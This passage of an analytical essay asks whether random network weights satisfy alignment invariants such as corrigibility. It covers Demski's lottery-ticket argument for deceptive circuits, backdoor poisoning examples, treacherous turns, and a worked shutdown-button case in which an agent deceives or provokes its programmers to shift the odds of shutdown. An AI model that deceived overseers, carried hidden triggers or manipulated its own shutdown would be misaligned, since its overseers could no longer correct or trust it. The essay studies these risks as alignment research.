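One commenter thought that Armstrong had misread ALBA. The amplified overseer is supposed to consider more consequences than a human could, so its feedback should stay sensible in situations further from ordinary life. Each agent also maximizes only its next piece of feedback, not a total over time, so any long-term planning has to come from the feedback. If the feedback is bad in extraordinary circumstances, the agent should be incompetent there, and the commenter found it hard to see how it would take over the world. Armstrong answered that this was roughly how he would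 run ALBA in practice, and that his objection was to the theory.

The commenter's point makes the takeover less plausible, but it does not resolve the problem with the idea of alignment at a given capacity. The problem shown in the table requires only that new abilities bring new options and that r ranks some of them wrongly.

Another reader made a simpler objection to Armstrong's example, which is that if r is aligned only in the cases people envisioned, it was never aligned in general. In this reader's view, the designers should have asked for general alignment from the start, and an agent "foundationally aligned with underlying values" would stay aligned as its capacity grew. Christiano's answer also relies on a general property, but his property concerns what the agent is trying to do.

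### Trying to help and trying to do nothing

Christiano agreed that his abstractions might not make sense and that this was a likely place for his approach to fail. But he used "aligned at capacity c" to describe an agent that tries to do what we want on every input, with competence c, rather than one that behaves well on everyday inputs. He thought Armstrong's objection no longer held once "aligned" was read as "is trying its best to do what we want."

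In Armstrong's story, one agent chooses the reward function r for the next. Christiano considers a case where people can clearly see that maximizing r would be worse for their interests than, say, leaving them in meaningful control. An agent that chose r anyway would not have been trying to do what they wanted. In terms of the table, an agent that was trying to help would leave people's brains alone, or at least ask first, even after it became able to alter them, because its motive would not depend on how many options it had.

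Armstrong doubted that this made the problem easier, because people are easy to manipulate and it is hard to establish what they really want in exotic circumstances. He asked whether Christiano's assumption was any more modest than assuming that the first AI already has the right values. Christiano answered that he does not know what Armstrong really wants even in ordinary circumstances, but could still try his best to help Armstrong get it. He said the same would be true if Armstrong were an alien whose mind had nothing in common with his own.

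Christiano's example of a weak system with a good motive was a supervised learner, which learns from examples of correct answers. He thought it was "basically trying to do what I want, while usually being very weak," although it might generalize catastrophically to new situations. Armstrong replied that this caveat probably summed up his whole objection. They did not settle the matter. Christiano regarded bad generalization as a general machine learning problem that researchers could treat separately from the choice of reward. Armstrong thought that if nothing was wrong with the reward function, ALBA was unnecessarily complicated. Another commenter expected a typical bad reward function to look fine until people felt its later effects, so its flaws would not be "clear to humans" in time.

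For capable agents, Christiano's argument seems the more convincing one. A helpful child can grow into a helpful adult who has far more options and the same wish to help. But his answer requires the agent to have a motive, and his example is a learner that has already trained on something, which a randomly initialized network has not done.

In 2018 Christiano defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. Under this definition, an assistant who buys apples because he thinks the operator likes them is aligned, even if the operator prefers oranges. But Christiano added that alignment becomes hard to talk about when capabilities are very low. If the assistant can't recognize or communicate with the operator, it may not be meaningful to ask whether the two are aligned.

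A random network is well below that level. It can't make the mistake about the apples, because it has no beliefs about the operator that could be wrong. It isn't trying to do what the operator wants, or anything else. So it either fails Christiano's definition or falls outside it. In both cases, an induction with this kind of alignment as its invariant has no base case, not even a vacuous one.

Christiano thought "benign" would probably be a more useful concept than "aligned at capacity c," though still an extremely informal one. He described the opposite, "malign," as "actively optimizing for something bad." He noted that even a window is benign by this standard, though it won't protect you from seeing something that drives you crazy.

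A random network is benign if a window is, because neither is actively optimizing for something bad. This is not vacuously true, since the opposite claim is false of random weights, whereas both of the opposite claims about resisting correction were true of them. Benignity therefore gives the induction a proper base case, much as Hubinger's requirement that a model not be catastrophic does.

The drawback is that benignity guarantees less. Christiano notes that a benign AI might still blow up the world through incompetence. A network that optimizes for nothing is also benign for a different reason than a powerful network that optimizes for something good. Training has to produce optimization at some point, and its absence at the start does not determine what the network will later optimize for.

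### What a trivial base case leaves to the training steps

Many sound proofs have trivial base cases, including the one about the loop that adds up a list, and this is the obvious defense of the induction. However, the loop's base case does not distinguish the correct invariant from other candidates. Before the first pass, the total and the sum of the numbers read so far are both 0, so the total also equals twice that sum and minus that sum. If the first number is 5, the total becomes 5, but it would have to be 10 or −5 for the other two properties to hold. Adding each number to the total preserves only the first of these properties.

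A vacuous base case therefore does not make an induction invalid. But the induction works for the loop because a line of code establishes the inductive step, and training has no such line for corrigibility. The update rule lowers the loss, and whether that preserves corrigibility depends on what the loss rewards and how the network generalizes. Small weight changes do not establish the inductive step either, because the argument that each network will be much like the last fails at the point where the condition stops being vacuous.

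A network has property N if it never resists correction when it could, and property W if it always resists when it could. Let M_k be the first network in training that could resist correction in at least one situation.

1. Every network before M_k has both N and W, because none of them could resist in any situation.
2. M_k could resist in at least one situation, and there it either resists or doesn't.
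3. So M_k can't have both N and W.
4. The step from M_(k−1) to M_k has therefore broken at least one property that every earlier network had, however small the step was.

To show that N survived, a developer needs a fact about training that favors N over W, such as a loss that rewards accepting correction. The similarity between M_k and the network before it is not enough, because that network had both properties. The proof about the horses has the same weakness, since its inductive step fails between one horse and two, the first case where the claim is not trivial. In practice M_k is the real base case for corrigibility, and it needs its own evidence.

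Hubinger's induction does not fail in this way, because its invariant, that the network is not catastrophic, is not a conditional statement. But his inductive step relies on an overseer that can recognize acceptable models, and Barnett's argument is about how late in training such recognition becomes possible. Until then, the network is safe only because it is incapable. In their research agenda on aligning advanced machine-learning systems, Taylor and colleagues (2016) consider a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it critically depends on a system's "inability to come up with a particular strategy."

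The best answer to the vacuity objection may be that the ability to resist correction develops gradually. A weak language model can ignore a user who corrects its arithmetic long before any model could interfere with its own shutdown. Developers could look for N in these early, harmless cases and obtain something like Kupferman and Vardi's interesting witness. They would then have to show that the model would behave the same way with more options. Armstrong's example casts doubt on that inference, because his agent behaved well until it gained a crucial new option.

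## The view that random weights may already contain a deceptive part

Hubinger's base case and the vacuity objection both assume that a randomly initialized network contains nothing that could deceive anyone. Abram Demski questioned this in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), where he argued that, on some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis, deceptive circuits are already present when training begins.

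The lottery ticket hypothesis is a proposed explanation of why large networks train so well. A subnetwork is a network with some of its weights set to zero. A network with N weights has 2ᴺ subnetworks, because each weight can be kept or set to zero. Among so many, a few may happen to suit the task unusually well, and these are called winning tickets. If training works by finding winning tickets, it might find one that does well in training but behaves badly afterwards.

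### Demski's argument

The argument has four steps.

1. Let T be the training regime that the developers actually use.
2. Someone clever enough could construct another regime, T′, which produces a network that behaves the same on T, or nearly so, but malignly on some other inputs.
3. On lottery-ticket thinking, T′ would work by finding a suitable ticket in the random weights. That ticket is therefore already there when the developers train on T.
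4. Training on T could plausibly find the same ticket. The ticket performs well on T, so training has no reason to reject it, and the developers may well get a network that behaves as if they had trained it on T′.

Step 2 is the least likely to be wrong, because attackers can already do something like this with poisoned data. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a small sticker to the training data of a road-sign classifier and labels them as speed limits. The classifier learns to read ordinary signs correctly and to misread any stop sign with the sticker. Here T is the clean data and T′ is T plus the poisoned pictures. A test on clean pictures would not distinguish the poisoned classifier from a sound one.

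Demski first devised the argument as an objection to one form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, because he thought the conclusion was silly. He doubted that the existence of T′ alone was a good enough reason to expect a treacherous turn, in which a system that has appeared aligned changes its behavior at an opportune moment. By the time he published the argument, he was less sure that the conclusion was wrong.

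Demski aimed it at "basin of corrigibility" arguments. Like Hubinger's, these are inductive arguments that the network starts in a safe region, the basin, and training never takes it out. He observed that most proposals focus on the training method and give little attention to the starting point, possibly because they rely on random weights not being actively deceptive. He concluded that they have to address the base case. A method that can steer away from deception only while there is none won't work on a network that already contains some.

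Demski's argument does not quite contradict Hubinger's base case, which is a claim about the whole network. A network that outputs noise is harmless, whatever its subnetworks would do on their own. But if training only has to strengthen a deceptive part that already exists, the random network could be close to the danger zone. Hubinger counts this as a possible failure of the safe initialization condition, although he thinks it unlikely.

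### Versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis

Whether a random network already contains a deceptive ticket depends on which version of the lottery ticket hypothesis is true. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that a random network contains a subnetwork, or ticket, that can match the full network's accuracy if it is trained alone from its original starting weights, in at most the same number of steps. The ticket still has to learn the task. They also made a stronger conjecture, which they did not test directly, that when the full network trains, gradient descent finds a well-initialized subset of the weights and trains it.

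A stronger version found in alignment discussions holds that some subnetwork is already decent at the task before training, and that training strengthens it and weakens the others. In *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this picture useful but finds its strongest forms implausible. For example, he doubts that a random network already contains a circuit for recognizing dogs.

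Demski's comments introduce the "ensemble learning hypothesis," on which a large network is a collection of many hypotheses and learning sorts through them for a good one. In its simplest form the network's output would be

f(x) = a₁h₁(x) + a₂h₂(x) + a₃h₃(x) + …

where each h is a complete hypothesis about the task and training adjusts only the coefficients a. To learn either honest or deceptive behavior, such a network would have to be large enough to represent both, and they would both be in the random weights.

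Wentworth's own version does without subnetworks. Let θ be the list of all the weights, θ₀ their random starting values, and Δθ a change in them. For small changes,

f(θ₀ + Δθ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + Δθ · ∇f(θ₀, x)

where ∇f lists how fast the output changes as each weight changes. Every choice of Δθ makes the right-hand side a different function of the input x. The set of all these functions is the parameter tangent space, and its members are Wentworth's lottery tickets. He relies on research suggesting that the weights of very large networks move so little during training that the approximation stays accurate. The random draw then fixes the set of tickets, and training finds one that fits the data. Because large networks have far more weights than they need, many tickets fit perfectly, and Wentworth says that training in effect picks one of them at random.

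| Version | What the random weights contain | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| Original hypothesis | a subnetwork that would train well alone | left open |
| Conjecture | the same | finds that subnetwork and trains it |
| Strong version | a subnetwork that is already decent at the task | reinforces that subnetwork and damps the others |
| Ensemble | many complete hypotheses | gives more weight to the good ones |
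| Tangent space | every function within reach of a linear change in the weights | finds one that fits the data |

A commenter on Alex Flint's survey *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* argued that the important feature for safety is whether training selects a model or constructs one. The commenter's extreme example of selection was Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that starts with every possible program, including deceptive ones, and discards those that don't match the data. Biological evolution instead constructs its products, and it took a long time to produce anything with goals.

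The tangent space version worried people most. Flint's survey quotes a comment by Daniel Kokotajlo, who reasoned that if training throws out the tickets that score less than perfectly and picks randomly among the rest, a high-scoring deceptive agent is as likely to be picked as any other remaining ticket. Kokotajlo expected more high-scoring agents to be deceptive than aligned, and so expected training to pick a deceptive one.

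A network with two weights is enough to test this reasoning. Let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₂ is 1 if the input contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. The random starting weights are w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.2. In T the trigger never appears and the right answer is 3x₁. T′ adds examples with the trigger, for which the right answer is 3x₁ − 100.

The malign function 3x₁ − 100x₂ is in the tangent space from the start, at Δw₁ = 2.5 and Δw₂ = −99.8. It fits T perfectly, as do 3x₁, 3x₁ + 100x₂ and infinitely many others, but training on T does not make them all equally likely. The gradient for w₂ is proportional to x₂, which is always 0 in T, so w₂ never moves. Training ends at 3x₁ − 0.2x₂, and the network's response to the trigger is still the small random one it had at initialization. Only the extra examples in T′ can move w₂ to −100.

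In this example, step 3 of Demski's argument is true and step 4 is false. The same holds for linear models more generally, because gradient descent on a squared-error loss ends at the perfect fit closest to the starting weights. "At random" therefore refers to the random draw of those weights, and training is very unlikely to produce a function far from them, even if that function fits the data.

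The example does favor the skeptic, because the trigger has its own weight. In a real network the same weights handle many kinds of input, so training on T also changes behavior on inputs outside T, and could produce a consistent policy that turns out badly on them. This happened with the agent that learned to seek red things when its trainers wanted it to seek doors. But such behavior would come from what T teaches and how the network generalizes, so it would not require a malign ticket in the initial weights.

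### What researchers have found in random networks

To find winning tickets, Frankle and Carbin trained a full network, removed the weights with the smallest absolute values, reset the rest to their original random values, and trained what was left. This subnetwork trained faster and was more accurate on new data than the same subnetwork trained from fresh random values. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* reports their results for a small network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images. With 21.1% of its weights, the network was more accurate than the full network after fewer training steps, and with 3.6% it performed almost identically to the full one.

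The result was weaker on larger networks, where Frankle and Carbin had to reset the weights to their values from 1% to 7% of the way through training because the initial random values did not work. *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (2021) showed that large networks can be reset to their initial values if the training method is stable enough. But its experiments supported the explanation that a winning ticket merely retrains to the region of weights that the full network had already reached. If so, nobody could have found the ticket without first training the full network.

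This weakens step 3. The ticket that makes T′ work may form only during the first few percent of training on T′, in which case a network trained on T would not contain it. Another result in Flint's survey counts against the step. Morcos and colleagues found that a winning ticket from one dataset and optimizer still trained well with others. Its starting weights apparently helped training in general rather than encoding a particular task. A ticket that suits T′ for this reason would also suit T, and would not contain the malign behavior.

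Other experiments come closer to Demski's premise, because they find subnetworks that work without any training of their weights. A mask marks each weight in a network as kept or removed, and Uber's *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* calls the masks that produce these subnetworks "supermasks." One kind of supermask left an untrained network with an error rate of about 20% on MNIST. That is better than guessing, which would give 90%, but worse than a simple linear classifier, which gets about 12%. When the researchers optimized the mask directly, the random network reached about 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes.

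In 2020 Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues obtained much better results at a larger scale. They gave every weight a score and used only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. Gradient descent adjusted the scores, while the weights kept their random values. In a random Wide ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 69 million weights, they found a subnetwork that was smaller than a trained ResNet-34 but matched its accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs.

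Mathematicians have since proved that such subnetworks must exist if the random network is large enough. The discussion under Flint's survey collects the main results. Malach and colleagues showed in 2020 that a random network can be pruned to approximate any target network of width d and depth l, if the random network is twice as deep and wider by a factor of order d⁴l². For a target of width 100 and depth 5, d⁴l² is 2.5 billion. Later work reduced the factor to the order of log(dl), about 6 here, ignoring constants. A 2021 paper on "multi-prize" tickets proved that a large enough random network contains subnetworks that match a trained network, need no further training, and still work when each weight can take only two values. Hubinger cites this result when he considers whether the final network might already exist at initialization.

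Random networks can also perform tasks without having any weights removed. In 2024 Ziqian Zhong and Jacob Andreas trained only the embeddings of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The embeddings turn input tokens into numbers and the network's final numbers into predictions. All the layers in between stayed random. The networks still learned to do modular arithmetic and decimal addition, recall items from earlier in the input, and check whether parentheses balance. They could also produce text with some features of natural language.

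This is stronger evidence of abilities in random weights than a mask provides, because training can't change the layers that do most of the computing. It can change only how the problem is encoded for those layers and how the answer is read from their output. That still leaves a good deal of freedom, since separate input and output embeddings would contain 204,800 trainable numbers with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and a width of 1,024. The tasks also have short, exact rules, and the experiment gives no evidence that the random layers contained facts about the world.

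*Training the Untrainable*, also from 2024, used random networks as guides for other networks. The network in training had to do its task while keeping its internal activity similar, layer by layer, to that of a frozen guide. Even untrained guides helped. For example, they could reduce the severe overfitting of fully connected networks on image recognition. Since an untrained guide has not been trained on the task, it passes on part of the bias built into its architecture. Any random draw of the same architecture would provide much the same bias, whereas a lucky ticket depends on the particular draw.

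An older result has a similar explanation. In 2009, Jarrett and colleagues found that small image-recognition networks with random filters could do almost as well as networks with learned ones. Wentworth interprets this to mean that simple features such as edge detectors appear by chance, but that the deeper layers still need training.

Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) also challenge the lottery analogy itself in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*. They call it "intuitive but misleading" because it treats subnetworks as if they were isolated from the rest of the network. During ordinary training, every neuron combines signals from a huge number of overlapping subnetworks, and no neuron's output shows what one of them would produce alone.

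Wentworth gives the example of a mask that turns part of a random network into a dog detector. The neurons in that part did not respond to dogs before the mask disconnected everything else. Gradient descent trains the connected network, where those neurons' activity does not correlate with dogs, so there is no reason to expect it to strengthen them. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* also cautions that good subnetworks can exist at initialization without gradient descent finding or focusing on them.

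### What the search for a subnetwork supplies

The proofs are less alarming because they show that pruning can produce any target network. A large enough random network contains a deceptive subnetwork in the same sense that it contains an honest one or one that plays chess.

Someone who reads through random letters to find the letters of a 12-letter message in order will need to read 312 on average, since each letter of the message takes an average of 26 tries. Deleting the rest leaves the message. This works equally well for a threat and a compliment, so the message comes from the choice of what to delete, and the random letters did not contain it in any useful sense.

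A comment under Wentworth's post applies this to networks. The commenter imagines a network in which every pair of nodes has several connections, with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A mask that keeps only the connections with weights 64, 8, 4 and 1 gives a total weight of 77. With eight connections, a mask can produce any whole number from 0 to 255, and the mask is that number written in binary. Masks can therefore turn this network into any circuit with the same number of nodes, but the commenter thought it wrong to say that the original network has anything useful in it.

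Random weights work almost as well as powers of two. Twenty random numbers have about a million (2²⁰) subsets, and the subset sums usually lie so close together that any target of moderate size is very close to one of them. Each extra number doubles the number of subsets, so the number of random weights needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision, as does the number of binary digits needed to write a weight down. The later proofs need so little extra width because the mask can encode the target's weights efficiently.

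The amount of information a mask can hold is easy to calculate. A mask over N weights has N yes-or-no entries, so it carries up to N bits. If it must keep a fixed share p of the weights, the limit is about

N × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

Frankle and Carbin's small MNIST network has 266,200 weights, not counting biases. A mask that keeps 21.1% of them can hold about 198,000 bits. MNIST has 60,000 training images, each labeled with one of ten digits, so each label carries at most log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits. The labels total at most about 199,000 bits, and the mask could therefore store nearly all of them. A mask that keeps 3.6% of the weights can still hold about 60,000 bits, or one per image. In the experiment by Ramanujan and colleagues, the labels of the 1.28 million training images total at most 12.8 million bits, while a mask over 69 million weights can hold several times as much.

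These figures are upper limits. A successful mask may use only a small part of its capacity if many other masks would have worked equally well. If a share q of candidates would succeed, picking out a successful one takes log₂(1/q) bits. For example, if about one neuron in 1,000 happens to detect edges, selecting one takes about 10 bits. Specifying an edge detector from scratch would take far more, so it is fair to say that the network already contained one. If selecting a subnetwork takes as many bits as writing out its weights, the search has built the subnetwork.

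"Deconstructing Lottery Tickets," the paper that introduced supermasks, suggests that masking is itself a form of training. The subnetworks performed well when the researchers set the unwanted weights to zero, as is usual, but not when they froze those weights at their initial values. The researchers suspected that these weights had been moving toward zero anyway, so removing them continued what training had begun. They also found that a subnetwork still trained well when they replaced the initial value of each surviving weight with +1 or −1, according to its original sign, so the sizes of the initial weights mattered little.

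Flint's survey also describes a Google Brain experiment that replaced random weights with a single value shared by every weight. Researchers searched for network architectures that could control simple simulated systems this way, and the networks they found worked whether the value was 1, 2 or 10. Identical weights can't encode a skill, so the networks' ability must have come from the search over architectures.

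In a thread about Flint's summary of Demski's argument, one participant remarked that a rock "contains" deceptive agents in the same sense, since someone who viewed the rock as a giant mixture of computations could surely find some that implement such agents. But to find an agent in a rock, the observer needs a rule that matches the motions of atoms to steps of a computation, and that rule would have to contain essentially all the bits needed to specify the agent. The same is largely true of a mask that turns random weights into a deceptive model.

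One important difference between a network and a rock is that training changes the network, while nobody is running a process that gradually turns rocks into the agents one could read into them. Demski's argument therefore depends on how many of the bits that pick out a deceptive ticket would come from ordinary training on T.

### Whether training would select a deceptive ticket

Training on T provides plenty of information about how to do well on T, but none directly about how to respond to a trigger that is absent from T. If the malign behavior is a separate addition, like the response to the sticker on the stop sign, the information for it has to come from the poisoned examples in T′.

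One of Demski's readers made this objection with an analogy. Suppose someone could brainwash you so that you became violent on hearing a certain codeword but otherwise behaved exactly as you do now. You are the "ticket" that makes this possible, so the ticket is already present. But nobody has brainwashed you, so hearing the codeword won't make you violent. Similarly, the ticket behind T′ may become deceptive only because of T′.

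Demski agreed that this fits the original lottery ticket hypothesis and would remove the worry there. He thought it fit the tangent space version less well, presumably because the tickets in that version are complete functions, including any malign behavior. The two-weight example suggests that the objection still holds, because training on T did not come close to the malign function even though the tangent space contained it in full detail.

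Experiments on backdoors are also more consistent with the reader's account. *Quarantine* (Chen, 2022) found that in networks that acquired a backdoor in training, a sparse subnetwork can carry nearly all the backdoor while performing only at chance on clean inputs. Such a subnetwork would have no advantage in training on T, where all the inputs are clean.

The same reader suggested that even if deceptive tickets are present from the start, benign ones may outnumber them and so determine what the network does. Demski replied that this could be a good way to establish the base case, if the math works out for the particular argument. A method that assumes there is no deception at all would still rest on a false assumption.

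The effect of a deceptive ticket depends on how training combines the tickets. Suppose an ensemble has nine benign hypotheses and one deceptive one, all with identical outputs on T, and training gives each a coefficient of 0.1. If the benign ones output +1 on some new input and the deceptive one outputs −1, the total is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, close to the benign answer. But T does not limit how large a hypothesis's output can be outside T. If the deceptive one outputs −20, the total is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, which has the deceptive hypothesis's sign even though the benign ones outnumber it nine to one. If training picks a single ticket instead of averaging them, the chance of getting the deceptive one is 10%. A benign majority therefore provides little protection if fully formed deceptive hypotheses are present.

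They also provide little support for Kokotajlo's fear that deceptive agents are the majority. There may well be more bad goals than good ones, but we can't infer from that how often random weights, adjusted to fit T, would produce an agent with each goal. Kokotajlo commented that such agents should outnumber aligned ones without giving a reason, and someone replied asking why.

Another reader doubted that gradient descent would strengthen weak deception. The usual argument that training makes a deceptive model more deceptive, because honesty would raise its loss, applies only to a model that deceives well enough to benefit from it. The reader compared weakly deceptive models to friends who were so bad at lying that trying to deceive people wasn't worth it for them. If a random network contains only a trace of deception, many small changes should reduce the loss without strengthening the deception.

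The ensemble formula supports this for a network near its random start. The gradient for a hypothesis's coefficient depends on how well that hypothesis's outputs match the network's current errors. A hypothesis that already performs the task well would get a large gradient whether it was honest or deceptive. A crude precursor of deception outputs something close to noise, so its gradient has almost no consistent direction. To grow, the precursor would first have to be useful for some other reason. Demski agreed with the reader, but noted that training methods will differ in how much deception they can tolerate at the start, so anyone making a basin argument has to specify how much it allows.

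Hubinger argues that random weights are very unlikely to contain the understanding of training that deception requires. His claim holds for the network as it is when training begins, even though the pruning proofs contradict it if taken literally. If pruning a random network can approximate any target, it can approximate a model that understands its training perfectly. But the proofs assume that someone already has the target and chooses the mask to match it, so the understanding comes from the mask.

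Demski later discussed the subject with the alignment researcher Alex Turner, who had conjectured that a network trained by prediction and imitation would not model its own training process in detail. Demski found this reasonable for smaller networks, but he argued that at some size, the random subnetworks already implement both the desired hypothesis and the undesired one. Training would then need gradients that point specifically toward the desired hypothesis and away from the undesired one.

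Turner expected this argument to fail, though he said he did not know enough machine learning theory to be very confident. Gradient updates change the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and he expected most of that change to go toward simpler things than a model of training. In his account, a network first develops low-level features such as edge detectors, because they help on many examples and take few steps to compute. Those features then influence what it learns next. It might eventually model its trainers and even deceive them, "but not right away."

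Turner also thought the argument proved too much. One can imagine a subnetwork that models its training process and aims for a low loss under any loss function, even a perfect one. If being able to imagine such a subnetwork were enough reason to expect training to favor it, no loss function would be safe. This made Turner suspicious of the argument, and he objected that it singles out one hypothesis from an enormous range of motivations that the first few gradients could equally well strengthen. Demski was willing to accept the conclusion. He suggested it might be the cleanest explanation of why alignment is so hard by default, and expected that developers would need loss functions that depend on the network's internals as well as its outputs.

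They disagreed most about simplicity. Demski said that a measure of simplicity that reliably filtered out models of the training process would basically solve the problem of deceptive inner optimizers, if it was compatible with everything else developers want, but he didn't think anyone had found one. The shortest program that fits a large amount of data from our universe may well model the universe, including the training process. Small circuits that perform complex tasks also tend to work like algorithms rather than lookup tables, and so to model the world in some depth. Turner replied that he was making a weaker claim, about what a network learns first. That claim is enough for the base case because it places the danger some way into training, though it doesn't establish how far.

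## Which alignment properties random weights satisfy, and which they fail

Even if training takes a while to produce anything deceptive, as Turner expects, the safety induction requires a precisely stated property that random weights satisfy and training could preserve. The wording matters because a random network can satisfy one version of a property and fail another that sounds almost the same.

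### Harmless outputs

The simplest candidate property is that the network produces no harmful output on any input it could realistically receive. If a network assigns equal probability to each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the chance that it outputs a given string of 20 tokens is 1/50,257²⁰, or about 10⁻⁹⁴.

A random network is very unlikely to write any harmful string, even though there are many of them. If a good language model has a loss of 3 nats per token on English text, there are roughly e⁶⁰, or 10²⁶, plausible English strings of 20 tokens, most of them harmless. The random network writes each one with probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴, so the chance that it writes any of them is about 10²⁶ × 10⁻⁹⁴ = 10⁻⁶⁸. After a billion billion inputs, the chance is about 10⁻⁵⁰. Real untrained networks don't choose tokens perfectly uniformly, but the tokens they favor are arbitrary, which does little to help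 them form sentences.

The property therefore holds almost surely, and it isn't vacuous. A very capable network could also have it, so it is a better invariant than "the network can do nothing." But random weights satisfy it only because they make every specific answer of that length improbable. A correct 20-token answer also has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴, and training has to make such answers likely, which removes the only thing that made harmful answers unlikely.

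The result also depends on what the outputs control. A random network's output is harmless only where harm requires a long and specific output. If someone connects the network to a switch with one safe and one dangerous setting, it will select the dangerous one about half the time.

### Acceptable if capable

Another candidate property is that the network behaves acceptably if it scores at least c on some capability test. A random network scores below any sensible c, so it satisfies this property vacuously.

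Lowering c doesn't help. If c were 20% on MMLU, even a perfectly uniform model would count as capable, so the statement would no longer be vacuous. But it would then mean only that a network that outputs noise behaves acceptably, which is the previous property.

### Safe under any further training

A stronger candidate is k-safety. A network is k-safe if it is not catastrophic now and would not become catastrophic after any further training of up to k steps. Random weights may be k-safe for small k, but they can't be for large k, because developers can train them into almost any model, including a catastrophic one.

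"Any further training" needs some limits, or no network would pass. Let θ be the current weights and θ* the weights of a catastrophic model with the same architecture. If the loss may be any function of the weights, someone could choose half the squared distance between θ and θ*. Its gradient is θ − θ*, so one step of size 1 gives

θ − (θ − θ*) = θ*

and the network becomes catastrophic immediately. A useful definition has to restrict the loss, the data and the step size.

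Even with those limits, k-safety is not an invariant. If a network is 10,000-safe, it is guaranteed to be only 9,999-safe after one training step, and after 10,000 steps the guarantee has run out. The guarantee would last only if the network were k-safe for every k. Random weights are not, and most useful networks wouldn't be either, since anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to behave badly.

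### Corrigibility as Soares and colleagues define it

Arguments about corrigibility usually draw on *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which defines an agent as corrigible if it "tolerates or assists" many forms of outside correction, and lists what this requires. A random network meets the requirements that can be met by doing nothing.

| Requirement | Does a random network meet it? |
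|---|---|
| Tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off | yes |
| Preferably, assist those attempts | no |
| Don't try to manipulate or deceive the programmers | yes |
| Repair broken safety measures, or at least report them | no |
| Preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new agents it builds | only in that it does nothing to reduce that ability |

Soares and colleagues also study a smaller problem, in which an agent has a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent maximizes a utility function U, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. U should meet five desiderata:

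1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed.
3. It gives no incentive to cause the button to be pressed.
4. It gives an incentive to build new agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal goal.

The second and third are hard to meet together. Suppose the agent can act honestly, deceive the programmers, or provoke them. The chance that they press the button is 50% if the agent is honest, 10% if it deceives them, and 90% if it provokes them. If they don't press it, honesty is worth 10 and deceiving or provoking them is worth 9. If they do, the agent shuts down and receives c.

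| Reward c for shutting down | Honest | Deceive | Provoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | **8.3** | 2.7 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

If the reward for shutting down, c, is low, the agent deceives the programmers so that they leave it on, and if c is high, it provokes them into pressing the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. The agent does best by being honest when c equals the best value it can get without a press, because it then gains nothing by changing the odds of one. Soares and colleagues examine this way of making an agent indifferent to its button, but say that no proposal had yet been shown to meet all their criteria.

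A random network doesn't compare these values. Given a menu of three actions, it chooses each about a third of the time whatever c is, so it deceives or provokes the programmers in about two thirds of its runs. It still satisfies the second, third and fourth desiderata, because they rule out incentives and the network has none.

The random network fails the first desideratum, though. If the agent has ten possible actions and one of them is to shut down, the network selects that one about a tenth of the time, whether or not anyone has pressed the button. A button that cut the power would stop the network, but it would stop any other program too. The network also fails the fifth desideratum, since it has no normal goal to pursue.

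Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on alignment, has a definition that random weights fit much better. Its article *Corrigibility* requires that an agent have no preference or pressure to interfere with correction, and that it not try to deceive its operators or obscure its thinking. The agent should also want any agents it builds to be corrigible, or else have no preference to build any. A random network meets all these requirements. The article places active help, such as rebuilding a broken shutdown button, in a "stronger form" outside the main specification, because people might prefer an AI to be passive about its own shutdown.

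Whether a random network is corrigible depends partly on whether corrigibility includes helping, but both definitions were written for agents that would have reasons to resist correction. Soares and colleagues note that it is easy to make a simple program shut down at the press of a button. The problem begins when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the button or manipulating the people who might press it.

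### The best case for calling random weights corrigible

The strongest evidence that the network is corrigible is that training can change any of its weights, and the network does nothing to prevent this.

Every network can be updated, because the training program computes the new weights and writes them into memory, and the network has no way to block this. This property therefore doesn't distinguish a random network from a deceptive one, which can protect its goal only indirectly, by producing outputs that score well in training. The two differ because the random network does not choose its outputs to influence its training.

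A random network has no incentive to resist its developers, which could be valuable. Soares and colleagues consider it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but can't, and they want one that never has the incentive. They compare adding penalties for deception to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. Developers who start from a random network have a chance to keep the incentive from forming, whereas a trained model may already have it.

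A random network doesn't resist its developers' updates, but it doesn't resist a saboteur's either. A corrigible agent, by contrast, is supposed to preserve its programmers' ability to correct it.

### A formal definition

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) formalizes the five shutdown desiderata. In the simplest version, an AI assistant can disable its off switch and act, wait for a human to approve the action, or shut itself down. It may also send the human a message.

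The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of five scores. The first is +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for either other move. The next three concern keeping the switch usable, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible effects, and the last measures success at the task. The weights are far enough apart that task success can't compensate for a safety failure. Nayebi proves that every optimal assistant then waits for approval, keeps the switch working and tells the truth.

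A random network that chooses evenly among the three moves waits a third of the time, so the chance that it waits ten times in a row is 1/3¹⁰, or one in 59,049. If its messages are random statements about the world, many will be false, and a false message counts as a lie even without intent to mislead. The network therefore fails Nayebi's definition, which is about what an assistant does, even though it passes a test of incentives.

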